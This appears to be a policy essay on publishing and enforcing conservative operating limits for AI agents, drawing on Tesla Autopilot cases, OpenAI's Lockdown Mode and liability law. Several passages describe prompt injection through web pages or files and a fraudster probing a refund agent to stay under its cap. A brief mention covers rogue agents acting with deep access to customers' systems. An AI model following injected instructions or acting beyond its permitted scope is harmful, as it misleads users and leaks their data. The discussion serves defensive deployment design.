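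For the questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and the simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. The decline is still large, but Google's model was a clear exception.

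The remaining disclaimers were less common where users most needed them. Across all years, they appeared in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment. On images, more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers, and developers may have thought disclaimers less necessary.

Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any warning shown below the chat on a website. Companies have since replaced all of these models. Sharma and colleagues recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to how serious the question is. Given how little effect the generic disclaimer had on the medical students, adapting disclaimers probably matters more than restoring them everywhere. For a question about drug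 interactions, for example, "Do not use this to decide on a dose" would be more useful than a reminder that the software is not a doctor.

### Showing the limit where people decide

OpenAI has moved some of its warnings closer to the point where users decide whether to turn a feature on. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a "short list" of existing features in ChatGPT, the ChatGPT Atlas browser and the programming agent Codex. The only example it gives is network access for Codex. The label appears on the settings screen where a developer turns that access on, with an explanation of what will change, what risks it may bring and when it is appropriate. The developer can restrict the agent to approved websites on the same screen.

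OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* says the label comes with an icon of an exclamation mark inside a shield, and often a "Learn more" link. Prompt injection is the most common risk. The page also says that OpenAI's standard warranties don't cover labelled features. A manager would want to know that before approving a labelled feature, since it affects who bears the loss.

This is much better than a generic sentence, because it concerns one feature and appears when someone is deciding whether to use that feature. But neither page gives an attack success rate, so a feature that fails once in a thousand attacks would have the same label as one that fails once in five. Also, only the person who changes the setting sees the label, and someone else may later give the agent a task.

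OpenAI's plans for removing the labels are vague too. In its announcement, OpenAI says it "will" remove a label once it determines that security advances have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use, but on its help page it says it "may". Neither document gives a date or a test result that would lead to removal. Users also need to be told when a label is removed, as *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* recommends, or they may keep avoiding a feature that has become safe.

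The airspeed indicator in a small aeroplane is a better model, because the pilot doesn't have to remember the limits or know how the manufacturer calculated them. The 2011 edition of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules required a red line on the dial at the never-exceed speed, a yellow arc below it for caution and a green arc for normal operation. The marks had to be clearly visible to the pilot. If a limit varied with altitude, the aircraft needed a way to show the right one at each altitude.

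A red line on a gauge works because a needle shows the current reading. Most AI products show users neither the limit nor where they are relative to it. A person using an office assistant may not know that a stranger's email has entered the session, so a rule against outside mail does not help them. The assistant's screen could display the least trustworthy source in the session and turn red when that source is outside the rating. Yellow could mark actions that need approval. Such signals would help newcomers most. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people trying AI agents for the first time misunderstood when and why they had to take over, even on simple tasks.

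### Rewriting a warning

Suppose that the furniture shop's agent displays a version of the usual sentence:

> Order Help can make mistakes. Check important information.

A customer whose table has a cracked leg wants to know whether it is safe to keep using it. The warning doesn't say whether Order Help can answer that, and the customer has no obvious way to check the answer. The shop's envelope excludes safety complaints, so the warning could say this instead:

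> Order Help can't inspect damaged furniture, so it can't tell you whether yours is safe. Stop using the item and call our safety team on the number below.

The shop should show this notice when a customer selects "damaged item", but not in conversations about delivery dates. The notice should be fixed text on the website so that the model cannot reword it. The shop's engineers need a different version that lists the kinds of message the software must pass to staff. Its managers need to know how often the software fails to pass one on.

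The shop should also test the new wording before relying on it. It could give volunteers a mix of invented problems, show each warning to half of them, and count how many call about the cracked leg. It should also count how many stop using Order Help for delivery questions, because people who avoid it for everything haven't learned where its limit is.

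## Must a published limit also be enforced?

Even a well-worded limit may do little if the product works just as well beyond it. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car within its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, is the best-documented example. For years Tesla told owners in the manual to use it only on certain roads, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere.

### Autopilot's road limits

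The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them. In 2017 it reported on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning across its path. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic. Tesla advised drivers to use it only on limited-access roads, which should have no crossing traffic, but this driver was on an ordinary highway with junctions.

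Tesla could have enforced the limit, because the car already used GPS, map data and its camera to identify the type of road. After the crash, Tesla began using the road type to set how soon the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel, but Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB recommended that carmakers block systems like Autopilot outside the conditions they were designed for, and that the safety regulator find a way to verify that they do. Five other carmakers described what they would do, but Tesla did not officially respond, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

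The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had found no defect after the Williston crash. It opened a new investigation in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). About half were unrelated or lacked enough data. The other 467 were of three types.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
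| Left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| Left the road after the driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 |

Tesla's recommendations excluded slippery conditions, so nearly a third of these crashes happened outside a published limit. The figures don't show how often drivers ignored that limit, because NHTSA didn't count trips without a crash.

Tesla did enforce one requirement, that drivers show they were paying attention, but drivers could pass its checks without watching the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 collisions where investigators could measure this. The NTSB had warned in 2017 that a hand on the steering wheel was a poor sign of attention.

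Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023. Teslarati reported that the software update added checks on drivers who used the steering feature off controlled-access highways and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not block Autopilot on other roads. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

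In April 2024, after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was enough, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested cars with the camera obscured, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

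### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

The facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla had stated in the owner's manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this one. Two limits that Tesla did enforce were also easy to get round:

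- Off highways, the car's cruise control had a cap of 45 mph. McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while Autopilot kept steering.
- The car locked drivers out of Autopilot after repeated warnings about inattention. McGee had 23 of these lockouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot.

McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving safely but testified that he had expected the car to avoid a collision. Judge Beth Bloom let the design defect claim go to a jury. In her view, the plaintiffs had evidence that it was unreasonably dangerous to let drivers use Autopilot where Tesla knew the system was unlikely to succeed.

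Tesla had a reasonable reply on causation. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that Bloom refused in February to set the verdict aside.

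Tesla has appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and business groups filed in support in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that restricting a system by location was not customary in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect it, and that such verdicts will discourage carmakers from offering new safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

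Even if the verdict stands, it does not establish that a maker must enforce every limit it publishes. The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: the system had no road restriction, no camera to monitor the driver, and no automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Nobody can tell how much the missing road restriction mattered to the jurors.

The case does show a weakness of written limits that better wording can't fix. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the victim was a third party, unlike in earlier Autopilot cases. Benavides Leon had no reason to read a Tesla manual, and reading one could not have protected her. The same is true of a customer whose data leaks because an employee used an AI agent outside its rating.

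### Cars that enforce their limits

Some carmakers restricted their systems by location. General Motors introduced Super Cruise in 2017 for use only on highways it had mapped. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot let drivers in California and Nevada take their eyes off the road, but only on certain freeways and at up to 40 mph.

A road restriction is not enough by itself. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on highways Ford has approved. In early 2024, two Ford cars in this mode hit stationary vehicles on interstates in Texas and Pennsylvania, killing three people. Both cars were on approved roads. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) mainly blamed the drivers, who were both distracted. One was also drunk and doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

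But the NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers use the system hands-free in work zones, set it to cruise at up to 20 mph above the speed limit, and switch off automatic emergency braking. At highway speed in the dark, the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle. So the envelope Ford enforced included conditions in which part of the system was likely to fail. The NTSB now wants federal guidelines under which carmakers would base maximum speeds on what the whole system can do, which is close to requiring a rating.

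### When nobody enforces the limit

Weight limits posted on bridges depend almost entirely on drivers obeying them. Reliable figures on how often overweight trucks cross these bridges are hard to find, so bridges offer little evidence on how well a sign works without enforcement. In one bad case, on Christmas Day 2015, a truck weighing about 30 tons crossed an old iron bridge in Paoli, Indiana, with a posted limit of 6 tons, and the bridge collapsed. The driver had seen the sign but did not know how many pounds 6 tons was.

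The extra strictness that engineers apply to weaker bridges protects against a driver who is 10% over, though not against one who is five times over. For an AI system, the effect of disobedience is easy to calculate. If a share *v* of use falls outside the envelope, and the system fails at a rate of $p_{in}$ inside it and $p_{out}$ outside it, then

$$\text{failure rate in use} = (1-v)\,p_{in} + v\,p_{out}$$

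Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks inside its envelope and once in ten outside it. If only 1% of its tasks fall outside, the overall failure rate doubles to about 2 in 1,000. Even if the agent never failed inside the envelope, the tasks outside it would still cause 1 failure per 1,000 tasks overall. In a case like this, a deployer gains more from keeping people inside the limit than from widening the margin within it.

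### How software can hold an AI agent inside its limits

An AI deployer has an advantage over a bridge owner because it can route everything the agent does through software it controls. That software has to be separate from the model, as with the furniture shop's refund cap.

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to list the websites, tools or files the system may use. This is safer than listing forbidden ones, because the software blocks anything new until someone approves it. Developers who use OpenAI's programming agent Codex can restrict both the sites it visits and the types of web request it makes. Allowing the agent to fetch pages but not submit forms blocks one way of sending out stolen data, but page requests can leak data too, so the list of sites matters more. An attacker can still leave instructions for the agent on any allowed site where strangers can post.

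Spending caps work if one system keeps the total. Suppose £50 remains of the furniture shop's daily allowance and ten copies of its agent check the balance at the same moment. Each would find enough money for a £50 refund, and together they could pay out £500. The payment software should reserve the money for each refund before releasing it.

An approval step holds an action until a person agrees to it. The software should show that person the payee and amount taken from the payment itself, because a misled agent may describe the payment wrongly.

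A deployer can also monitor conditions and reduce the agent's freedom when they change. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* sets out one way to do this. Software estimates the current state of the world, $\hat{w}$, and looks up an envelope for it:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{w}) = (L, \Pi, H)$$

*L* is the autonomy level, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and *H* is how far the agent may go before it must stop at a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dim but still within the permitted conditions, so the robot may use it below a set speed. If conditions get worse, the software may only tighten the envelope. Outside the permitted conditions, it restricts the plan or hands over to a person.

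This design is untested, and it depends on $\hat{w}$ being right. An office agent's software may not be able to detect that a document in an internal folder came from a stranger. The paper also lists gradual change in the environment as an unsolved problem.

The fallback needs as much thought as the detection. Some cars respond to an incapacitated driver by stopping in their lane with the hazard lights on, which is better than driving on but leaves a stationary car in traffic. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's order may likewise have cancelled the old order without placing the new one. Its deployer should decide in advance which steps the software must complete or undo before the agent stops.

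### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a narrower envelope of this kind. In February 2026, alongside its Elevated Risk labels, it introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts how ChatGPT connects to the outside world. It is meant to stop prompt injections from sending a user's data to an attacker. OpenAI calls the restrictions "deterministic", meaning that software applies them every time, whatever the model decides.

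| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network |
| Images in responses, file downloads | Limited or off |
| Deep Research, including shopping research | Limited or off |
| Agent Mode | Limited or off |
| Network access for code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Limited or off |
| Live connections to other services | Limited or off, though a workplace administrator can permit chosen apps and actions |

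At first, only organisations on certain plans, such as those for large companies, schools and healthcare, could use it. In June, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts and to smaller businesses that sign up online. OpenAI originally said that it was for executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users didn't need it.

Lockdown Mode removes most of the ways to communicate externally but leaves the other two parts of Willison's trifecta, private data and untrusted content, in place. A hidden instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file can therefore still reach the model and distort its answer. For example, a manager who asks for a summary of a supplier's proposal could get a dishonestly favourable one without any data leaving the conversation. Each app an administrator permits may also reopen a route for leaks, and the mode does not prevent ordinary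 mistakes.

OpenAI in effect gives one product two ratings, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. OpenAI's announcement, like the Elevated Risk labels, gives no attack success rate, so a company can see which features it would lose but can't tell how much safer it would be.

Personal users turn Lockdown Mode on in their own settings, and can presumably turn it off. This is less of a problem than it was with Autopilot, where the restrictions had to work against a driver determined to get around them. Lockdown Mode protects users from someone else, so most have little reason to turn it off until they need a feature it blocks.

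### The costs of enforcement

Agent Mode and Deep Research are among the main reasons to pay for ChatGPT, and an employee who loses them at work may paste the same files into a personal account that has no restrictions. A tight limit can therefore push the riskiest work to places the deployer can't monitor. The deployer could reduce the temptation by offering an alternative, such as a separate session with web access and no private files.

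Approval steps use up people's attention. If an employee sees 200 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful, the employee will see a harmful request about once every ten working days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones. Few people would still be reading closely by then, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's permission requests. A deployer can ask less often by letting software approve routine actions under a cap and having people review only the exceptions, such as a payment to a new supplier. If the deployer also records how long each decision takes, it can find reviewers who approve everything within a second.

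Some limits are hard to enforce however much a deployer spends, because software can't reliably recognise when someone has crossed them. One example is "Low-stakes tasks only". A request to tidy a spreadsheet looks low-stakes, but the spreadsheet may determine what 300 people get paid. A deployer could train a classifier to flag high-stakes requests. Suppose that 2% of requests are high-stakes, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 requests, it would catch 190 high-stakes ones, miss ten and stop 490 low-stakes ones. More than 70% of its alarms would be false, and reviewers would soon tire of checking them.

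It is usually better to replace the vague limit with rules that software can check. The company could block the agent from the payroll folder, cap how much money it can transfer and stop it from writing to anyone outside the company. These rules will exclude some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. A substitute can be a poor measure of what it stands for, as Tesla's use of a hand on the wheel as a sign of attention shows, so the company should check from time to time what its rules let through.

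### Which limits software can enforce

| Limit | Can software enforce it? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sites, tools and files | Yes | Strangers can post on an approved site |
| Spending, number of actions, running time | Yes | Small permitted actions add up, if the cap has no total |
| Source of content | Mostly, if software labels text when it arrives | An employee pastes outside text into an internal file |
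| Approval before an action | The pause, but not the attention | The reviewer approves everything |
| Topic | Partly, with a classifier | An unusual wording gets past it |
| Stakes or difficulty | Only through substitutes such as sums and folders | A harmless-looking task has serious consequences |
| What people do with an answer | No | Someone acts on a draft without checking it |

Deployers should enforce the limits in the first two rows, since this takes little effort and a written rule alone doesn't protect bystanders from people who ignore it. They can still publish limits that software cannot enforce if they label them as advice and don't assume full compliance when calculating a failure rate. The furniture shop can enforce its £50 refund cap completely. It can enforce its ban on legal claims only when its software recognises one, so it should test how many the software misses and publish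 that figure next to the limit.

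## What would a deployer gain or lose by publishing conservative limits?

The furniture shop's £50 cap on refunds limits its losses even if the shop never discloses it. A deployer could keep all its limits private and still get much of their safety benefit, so the case for publishing them depends on how customers, courts, insurers, rivals and attackers would use the information. Direct evidence is scarce because few deployers have published anything like a conservative rating.

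### Would publication prevent incidents?

A published limit could prevent some incidents, because customers would go elsewhere with requests that the agent handles badly. Managers would also find it harder to raise the limit quietly in a busy month, since outsiders could compare the old and new figures.

Restaurant grades offer a rough test of whether publishing a safety rating reduces harm. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores then rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 and attributed the fall mainly to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions in southern California before the grading began. They found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Restaurants are also an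 easier case than AI agents, because a public inspector sets the grade and every customer can see it on the way in.

### Failure to warn in US law

In the United States, someone harmed by a product can sue its maker for failing to warn them. These claims fall under state law, which varies, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under its approach, the injured person has to show that the danger was foreseeable, that a reasonable warning could have reduced it, and that the product was not reasonably safe without one. They also have to show that the missing warning caused the harm, which is difficult if they never read warnings. Courts in some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, and leave the maker to argue otherwise.

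A specific limit is a better defence against such a claim than the warning "AI can make mistakes". It also shows that the deployer knew of the danger, which may worry its lawyers. But a US court can usually order a company to hand over its internal test results, so a deployer that found a danger and stayed silent could be worse off than one that published the limit.

The Restatement generally requires a maker to remove a danger if it reasonably can, rather than just warn about it. A deployer that publishes a refund limit but leaves its agent able to exceed that limit therefore gives a plaintiff useful evidence. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the design claim went to a jury despite the road limits in Tesla's manual.

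It is unclear whether product liability law covers AI. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it could face product liability, negligence and failure-to-warn claims, and that courts had yet to settle whether AI systems are products or services. If an agent is a service, an injured customer would normally have to prove that the company was careless. Published limits would give the company some evidence of care if it kept to them, but would be evidence against it if it ignored them.

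Agents add to the uncertainty. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described a prospectus in which Anthropic warned that customers and users could sue over the actions of rogue agents, which may have deep access to a customer's systems and run for days. Anthropic also said that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It was also unclear when an agent's action legally binds the organisation that deployed it. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had suggested the week before that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct an agent, but he also asked whether an innocent user should answer for a result that nobody foresaw.

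A published list of permitted actions could help a court decide what an agent had authority to promise, provided that customers had reason to see it. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but another page of the airline's website said they could not. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800, because a customer had no reason to think that one part of the website was more accurate than another. A shop would have the same problem if it put its limits on a policy page but its agent exceeded them in chat.

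### Liability in the European Union

The EU has settled more of these questions in its revised Product Liability Directive. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product, and people can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. As corrected in May 2026, the Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

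Under the new rules, a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it has a product designed for it, presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on a product, or substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it. If the furniture shop put its own name on an agent that served customers in Ireland, the shop might share liability with the developer of the underlying model.

Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a machine operator's lapse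 of concentration. If customers will predictably ask a shop's agent about a cracked table leg, a notice telling them not to may not be enough to avoid liability.

A clear limit can still reduce what a deployer pays. If an injured person was partly at fault, perhaps because they ignored the limit, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. A third party's contribution to the harm is not grounds for doing either, so the deployer gets no such reduction when one customer ignores the limit and another is harmed. The deployer also cannot exclude this liability by contract.

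Publishing no limits also carries a risk. Once a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to. When a system is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, the court presumes one if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut either presumption, and a deployer could use documented tests and a stated margin as evidence.

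Many mistakes that an agent makes in an office or shop fall outside the Directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Other laws cover claims over purely financial losses, privacy breaches and discrimination. The Directive also does not treat information as a product, so a court may have to decide whether dangerous advice from an agent is a fault in the software or just bad information.

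### Insurance

An insurer has to estimate how often claims will arise and how large they will be. A limit that software enforces helps with estimating their size, since the furniture shop can tell the insurer that its agent cannot refund more than £2,000 a day.

Some insurers have become warier of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Other firms assess an AI system and then sell separate cover for it. Armilla, for example, launched a policy with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025 that can pay out if a system performs worse than it did at the initial assessment. A published rating could serve as the baseline for such a policy, though it may not lower the premium.

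For the largest developers, however, a refund cap would not make the worst potential losses insurable. Anthropic conceded in its IPO filing that its insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe, and that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company has also promised to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

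A deployer could even lose insurance cover by publishing a limit. An insurer might make the limit a condition of the policy and refuse any claim that arose from use outside it. A deployer should therefore be careful about offering insurers limits that it can't enforce, such as "low-stakes tasks only".

### Competition

Suppose one firm rates its agent for refunds up to £50, and a rival with an identical agent advertises £150 and mentions no margin. A buyer who compares the two numbers will think the rival's agent is three times as capable.

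Economic theory suggests that a cautious firm could benefit from publishing its limits. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove their quality cheaply, the one with the highest quality will publish its proof, the next best will follow to avoid looking worse, and buyers will become suspicious of any seller that doesn't. The argument fails if buyers cannot check or compare the claims, and at present they mostly can't, because each deployer chooses its own accepted failure rate and margin. A cautious firm can help itself by printing the tested limit next to the rated one. The furniture shop does this, so buyers can see that its agent also passed at £150.

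Anthropic's filing contains some evidence that developers worry caution will put them behind competitors. Almazora reported that Anthropic delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened protections against theft, and that it warned similar pauses could let competitors pull ahead. Anthropic also warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). But companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and neither warning is evidence that customers avoid a seller because it publishes more conservative limits.

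Buyers may care less about high published limits than sellers fear. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 large organisations by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did only simple, rules-based tasks, and just 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys sells help with such problems, so it has some interest in the result. Still, a buyer that holds back for lack of trust might buy more from a seller that publishes a credible limit.

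### Useful work forgone

Every conservative limit excludes some work that would have gone well. Suppose a limit sends *n* tasks a month back to staff, that the agent would have saved *b* on each, and that a mistake costs *c*. If the agent fails at a rate *p* and staff fail at a rate *s*, the monthly cost of the limit is

$$n\,[\,b+(s-p)\,c\,]$$

The furniture shop excludes photos of damaged goods. Suppose it gets 400 of these a month, the agent would save £3 on each, and a mistake costs £50. If the agent gets 1% of them wrong and staff make no mistakes, the exclusion costs £1,000 a month. It pays for itself only if it prevents at least that much fraud, equivalent to about one attack every two months that uses up the £2,000 daily refund allowance. If staff get 2% wrong, the exclusion costs £1,400 a month, because it moves work from the agent to less accurate staff.

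People who set limits easily forget *s* because staff rarely go through 3,000 test conversations. Cuneo and colleagues want a deployer to compare its agent with a credible alternative, such as ordinary automation or a service that people provide. If a limit makes the agent worse than that alternative, it is too strict, even if it looks safe.

### Attackers

Attackers can read a published envelope too. A fraudster who learns from the furniture shop's sample that nobody has tested the agent in languages other than English might try Portuguese. They could also ask for £49 to stay under the refund cap. Banks have a similar problem. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the US government, so some customers split their deposits to stay under that threshold.

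How much an attacker gains from a published limit depends mostly on whether software enforces it. If the agent passes every message in Portuguese to staff, the fraudster learns only that the agent won't handle those messages. If the shop lists other languages as untested but lets the agent answer anyway, it shows fraudsters its weak points. The shop should block an untested condition before announcing it. It can also publish the share of attacks that succeeded without describing the attacks.

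Secrecy would not protect the shop for long. A fraudster can open a chat and try Portuguese, and can find the refund cap by asking for larger refunds until the agent refuses. Honest customers, and managers comparing products, can't easily run such experiments.

### Ratings that go out of date

Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A deployer that moved to each new model and ran the same 3,000-conversation test on each would have run 9,000 conversations in about five months. It could instead stay on one version for as long as the provider offered it, but would miss the improvements in newer models.

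Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. A furniture shop has far less capacity for testing than Anthropic, so its most practical option is probably to rate the things that change slowly, such as the refund cap and the list of files the agent can read, and to put an early expiry date on any failure rate.

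US evidence law makes it easier to correct a rating after an accident. In federal courts, an injured person generally can't use a later precaution, such as a tighter limit, to prove that the earlier warning was inadequate. They can use it for some other purposes, such as showing that the precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

### Do people already derate informally?

If users already restrict agents to much less than the agents can do, a published limit might add little. The best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026.

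Half of the turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds. Even the 99.9th percentile, which reflects the most ambitious uses, was only about 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. That increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang" and an engineer might call a margin.

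Some of the figures on actions also look like derating. About 80% of the actions by customers' agents came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. However, Claude classified these actions, and it tended to overestimate how often a person was involved and could not distinguish real actions from tests.

In other respects, users do the opposite of what an engineer would do. NAVSEA lowers the limit on a chip in a harsh environment, but people supervised agents less closely on harder work. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones, so the margin was thinner where failures were probably more likely. This need not mean users were careless, because approving every step of a long task is impractical and experienced users may take on more of the complex work.

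Users also left less margin as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. After 750 good sessions, a user has learned something about ordinary failures on their own kind of work, but very little about rare attacks. Experienced users did interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users, so many of them had switched from approving actions to watching for trouble.

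A strict rating that required approval of every action would put at least two-fifths of experienced users' sessions outside the envelope, and people who routinely break one limit may stop taking the others seriously. Anthropic argues on similar grounds against laws that would require such approval. It sells agents and gains from lighter rules, but its data support a narrower version of its argument. A deployer should require approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, and check how often people comply.

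Informal derating also varies with the employee using the system, and nobody outside the firm can see it. A customer whose data an agent handles doesn't know whether the employee in charge has run ten sessions or a thousand.

### Do published limits shift blame to users?

A company that publishes a limit can point to it after an accident to shift blame onto a user. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The term fits an office worker who approves 200 actions a day and misses the harmful one, and a customer who overlooked a sentence on a policy page.

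The reply is that not publishing limits leaves users with the same risk and less information. Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, tested this by looking for six risks that Anthropic had described to investors on pages that users or business customers would reach. Each risk scored two points if users got the same specific fact, one if they got a weaker version or would have to find it on a research page, and none if only investors got it. The total was 6 out of 12, and only the warning about made-up answers reached users in full.

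On age checks, for instance, a parent would find a help page about systems that detect under-18s, while investors learned that minors had got past those systems. Ball chose and scored the risks alone, and marked Anthropic down for detailed research posts that ordinary users were unlikely to find. Even so, the company had written down facts about its products that many of their users would never see.

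Both sides have a point. For a limit to be fair, users need to see it before they act, have a realistic way to keep to it, and have somewhere else to take the excluded task. The deployer should also accept responsibility for failures inside the limit. The furniture shop, for example, could promise to cover any loss from a refund that its agent handles within the rating, so that the rating places obligations on the shop as well as the customer. Critics would be right to call the rating blame shifting if the shop only disclaimed responsibility for everything outside it.

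### Who should set the limit?

The four possible arrangements differ mainly in who knows enough to set a sensible limit and who has a reason to set a generous one.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider rates and the deployer derates | Each judges the part it knows best | Margins may pile up, or each may assume the other left one |
| The deployer alone decides | The limit fits the actual inputs, tools and customers | Small firms can't test much, and the deployer judges its own product |
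| An independent body certifies | Outsiders have more reason to trust the result | Slow and costly, and a new version may invalidate the certificate |
| Publish only raw test results | Experts can check everything | Nobody has decided what use is safe |

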